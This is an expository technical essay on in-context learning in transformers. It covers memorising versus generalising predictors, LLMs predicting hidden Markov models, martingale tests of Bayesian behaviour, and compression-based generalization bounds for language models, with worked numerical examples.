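In *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with different numbers of tasks. With few tasks, a model behaved like a Bayes predictor whose prior covers only those tasks. Above a threshold number of tasks, it behaved like ridge regression, which suits the full distribution the tasks came from, and it could solve new tasks. They called this non-Bayesian because ridge regression is not optimal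 for the finite set of training tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that the switch also depends on how long training lasts. They compared transformers with two exact predictors:

- The memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the K training tasks.
- The generalising predictor has the full task distribution as its prior.

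One of the three settings extends the coin example to urns with several types of ball. The generalising predictor adds one to each count, as Laplace's rule does for coins. Every training step used newly generated sequences from the same K urns, so the number of sequences grew while the number of tasks stayed at K.

For a fixed training time, transformers trained with a larger K behaved less like the memorising predictor and more like the generalising one. At intermediate values of K, a model first approached the generalising predictor, then shifted towards the memorising one with more training. More data from the same tasks can therefore make a model worse on new tasks.

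Wurgaft and colleagues model the network as a weighted average of the two predictors. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

γ t^(1−a) ΔL − ln 2 · (C_M^b − C_G^b)

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in average loss on the training tasks. C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data needed to run them. The second term favours the generalising predictor, which doesn't have to store a list of tasks. The first term grows with training until it outweighs the second, so the balance eventually switches to the memorising predictor unless ΔL is zero. If a = 1/2, the switch takes four times as much training when ΔL is halved.

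For coins, ΔL shrinks quickly as K grows. On sequences of 256 tosses, the generalising predictor loses an average of 3.4 bits per sequence compared with a predictor that knows the bias. With four training coins, the memorising predictor loses at most 2 bits, so memorising reduces the loss by at least 1.4 bits. With 100 coins, the reduction is only about 0.1 bits by a rough estimate, because many of the coins are too similar to tell apart in 256 tosses.

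A model with three free parameters (γ, a and b), fitted to checkpoints from 11 training runs, accurately described the networks' predictions. Across settings with different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions, the mean R² for linear regression was 0.97. The model also correctly predicted that the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with K. However, its measure of complexity is crude, and the fits cover only tasks from training. Two predictors are enough to describe the network in these settings, but may not be for more varied data.

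Raventós and colleagues held that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a model closer to the generalising predictor, but Wurgaft and colleagues saw models move slowly towards memorising even at high K. The measured threshold therefore depends on the length of training as well as on the data.

Some bounds assume that the trained model is an empirical risk minimiser. With unlimited sequences from K tasks, the minimiser in a rich enough class is the memorising predictor. A real network may generalise better than this predictor because training has not fully minimised its loss. Theorems that treat incomplete training only as an added error do not account for this benefit.

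### Language models on hidden Markov models

The prior over tasks is unknown for a large language model trained on ordinary text. Experimenters can still generate prompts from a known process and compare the model's predictions with those of a predictor that knows the process's parameters. The difference then includes the prompt-length term.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from 234 synthetic hidden Markov models, without further training. As the prompt grew from 4 to 2,048 symbols, accuracy often approached that of the Viterbi algorithm with the true parameters. It did so most reliably when the process was fairly predictable and the hidden state changed quickly. Slow mixing delayed the improvement. At a given level of randomness, the number of hidden states made little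 difference.

An optimal predictor has to average over the hidden states, so the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most likely sequence of states, is not quite the right reference. Suppose state A has probability 0.4 and produces the symbol 0 next, while states B and C have probability 0.3 each and produce 1. The most likely state produces 0, but 1 is the better guess because its total probability is 0.6.

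*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this exact average, computed with the true parameters, as the reference. It tested 12 models with up to 8 billion weights on 75 hidden Markov models, with prompts of up to 4,096 symbols. Predictions again approached the optimum as the prompt grew, but failed to do so for some combinations of model and process.

Dai and colleagues then studied how the models make these predictions. A linear probe, which reads a quantity off a network's internal activity, recovered the exact posterior over hidden states from Qwen-3-1.7B. A network may carry information that it does not use, so they also altered the activity and checked whether the output changed as expected. In early layers, the probe could sometimes recover the posterior even though altering the activity did not have the expected effect. In OLMo-2-1B, the probe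 also worked, but none of the interventions had the expected effect.

Dai and colleagues found that, of the candidate algorithms, a predictor that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols had the strongest effect across the two regimes they examined. They conclude that the models rely on such finite windows even where a longer memory would lower the loss. If so, the error should eventually level off as the prompt grows, because a fixed window cannot use the extra evidence about the current state. The remaining error would belong to the Bayes gap, not to the prompt-length term. Good predictions over the tested lengths do not rule this out, particularly for fast-mixing processes, where a short window predicts almost as well as the full history.

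Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) examined ordinary Markov chains, whose states are visible, in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Their bound on the error in the predicted probabilities falls as 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, and recent Llama and Gemma models came close to this rate. This comparison tests the exponent itself, but the match does not show which algorithm the models use, because counting transitions and the Bayes predictor both give errors of order 1/√k for a fixed, well-mixing chain.

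### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test for Bayesian behaviour without knowing the prior. They use the fact that, when the order of the data carries no information, every Bayes predictor's prediction for the next observation must equal its average prediction for any later one, given the same prompt. Observations that the model generates itself contain no new evidence, so they shouldn't change its predictions on average.

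Laplace's rule shows how this works. After three heads in four tosses, it predicts heads with probability 2/3. Let the rule generate the next toss and add it to the prompt. With probability 2/3 the toss is a head and the new prediction is 5/7. With probability 1/3 it is a tail and the new prediction is 4/7. The average is

(2/3)(5/7) + (1/3)(4/7) = 14/21 = 2/3

The predictions form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value equals its current one. To test this on a language model, the experimenter has it extend the prompt many times and averages the change in its predictions between time steps. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) explains that this average should centre on zero.

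Falck and colleagues applied tests of this kind to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in three synthetic experiments. The property held on short continuations, but the predictions drifted on longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not fall with more data in the way a Bayesian learner's would. Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. In their drug trial example, a company that used a model to fill in the remaining patients' results could get an answer that depended on the order in which it filled them in.

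Passing the test would prove little, because the raw frequency h/k also passes, although it is the wrong rule for coins with uniformly distributed biases. A rule that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new toss passes too, although its predictions depend heavily on the order of the tosses.

A failure, on the other hand, can come from a tiny error. Suppose a model mixes 90 per cent of Laplace's prediction with 10 per cent of a fair coin's. After three heads in four tosses it predicts 0.65 instead of 0.667, which adds 0.0009 bits to its loss on the next toss. If it then generates its own data, its average prediction falls to 0.637 after ten more tosses, 0.613 after 100 and about 0.59 after 1,000. This drift is hard to detect over a short continuation but grows over a long one, much like the drift that Falck and colleagues observed. I don't know whether their models drifted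 for this reason.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail such tests and ask how much the failure costs in log loss. If the order of the examples carries no information, the model's excess loss over the Bayes predictor splits in two:

average excess loss with one ordering = excess loss after averaging predictions over orderings + cost of using only one

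The last term is never negative. Order sensitivity therefore has a price, which can be small.

Qwen2.5 models given 256 binary observations had a measured excess of 0.020 bits on the next observation with 7 billion weights and 0.011 bits with 14 billion. With four possible symbols, the excess was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These figures do not describe the raw outputs, because Chlon and colleagues mixed each prediction with 1 per cent of a uniform guess before scoring to keep the loss finite.

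The model's error of 0.020 bits is small compared with the 0.28 bits per toss lost by always predicting 1/2 when the coins' biases are uniformly distributed. But after 256 tosses, the Bayes predictor loses only about 0.003 bits from not knowing the exact bias, and the model's error is about seven times that. An error of this size also leaves room for noticeable order effects. By another of the paper's inequalities, predictions after two random orderings of the same data could differ by 0.17 in root mean square.

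The two papers measure different things. An in-context bound concerns prompts drawn from the real process, so the divergence is the relevant measure, and a model can fail the martingale test while staying within the bound. The drift matters more for long outputs that the model feeds back to itself. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025), whose method assumes Bayesian behaviour, also notes evidence that this behaviour is only approximate in long generation. Wurgaft and colleagues add that whether a model is Bayesian depends on the prior, since a model that generalises is Bayesian for the distribution behind its training tasks but not for the finite list of tasks itself.

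### When a bound is vacuous

A bound on expected loss is vacuous if it is no lower than the loss of a predictor that needs no training. For next-token prediction, the standard comparison is uniform guessing, whose loss is log W for a vocabulary of W tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a bound for it must be below 15.6 bits per token to be non-vacuous. A bound on excess risk must be below this figure minus the entropy of the text per token.

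Direct use of the number of weights fails badly. In the finite-class bound, every predictor gets an equal share of the failure probability δ. One can instead give a larger share to predictors with a short description. If a program can store the trained model in C bits, in a format fixed in advance, then with probability at least 1−δ

expected loss ≤ training loss + R √{[C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2n)}

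where R is the range of the loss and n is the number of independent documents. Mixing every prediction with 10 per cent of a uniform guess limits R to 18.8 bits. A model with 124 million weights of 16 bits each and 8 million training documents then has a complexity term of 174 bits, eleven times the loss of uniform guessing. To bring this term down to 5 bits, the whole model would have to fit into about 200 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of its original size.

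Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) achieved this degree of compression in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed procedure converts into changes to all the weights. For a GPT-2 model, this gave a bound of about 12.1 bits per token, below the 15.6 bits of uniform guessing.

A guarantee that the loss is at most 12.1 bits does not show that the model uses its prompt. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true in English, a predictor that ignores the prompt and uses only these frequencies has an expected loss of 10.9 bits. Bounds for in-context learning should therefore be compared with a stronger baseline than uniform guessing.

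### New tokens and new tasks

The bound becomes much tighter if n can count tokens. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues used a martingale argument to do this and obtained bounds below the level of uniform guessing for models as large as LLaMA 2 70B. The models needed far less compression and could still write good text.

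A rough calculation shows how much the change matters. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 2 bits each and a vocabulary of 32,000, and is trained on a trillion tokens. With the same 10 per cent smoothing, the complexity term is 4.0 bits if n counts tokens and 127 bits if n counts documents of 1,000 tokens each.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) tightens the token-level bound by using the variance of the loss as well as its range. With 20 training tokens per weight and again 2 bits per weight, a loss range of 12.6 nats gives a complexity term of 2.3 nats in the range-based bound. If the standard deviation of the loss is 2 nats, the leading term of a variance-based bound is about 0.7 nats.

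They also used the bound to explain why larger models generalise better. When developers scale up models and data together, the number of weights per token stays roughly constant, so the number of weights alone can't explain the improvement. But the variance of the loss falls, and larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are stored with few bits. Both effects lower the bound. This explanation is more direct than Gong and colleagues' appeal to a scaling law because it rests on quantities measured in the trained models.

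Counting tokens gives a weaker guarantee. Like other martingale arguments over tokens, this one covers only prefixes that occurred in training, and so only tasks in the training set. The memorising predictor makes the best possible predictions on those tasks, so it could satisfy a tight token-level bound while doing badly on a new task.

The looser document-level bound covers new documents from the same distribution, including those with new tasks, provided that the training documents are independent. To certify in-context learning, such a bound would also have to apply to predictions late in the prompt and fall below the lowest loss achievable without using the earlier examples.
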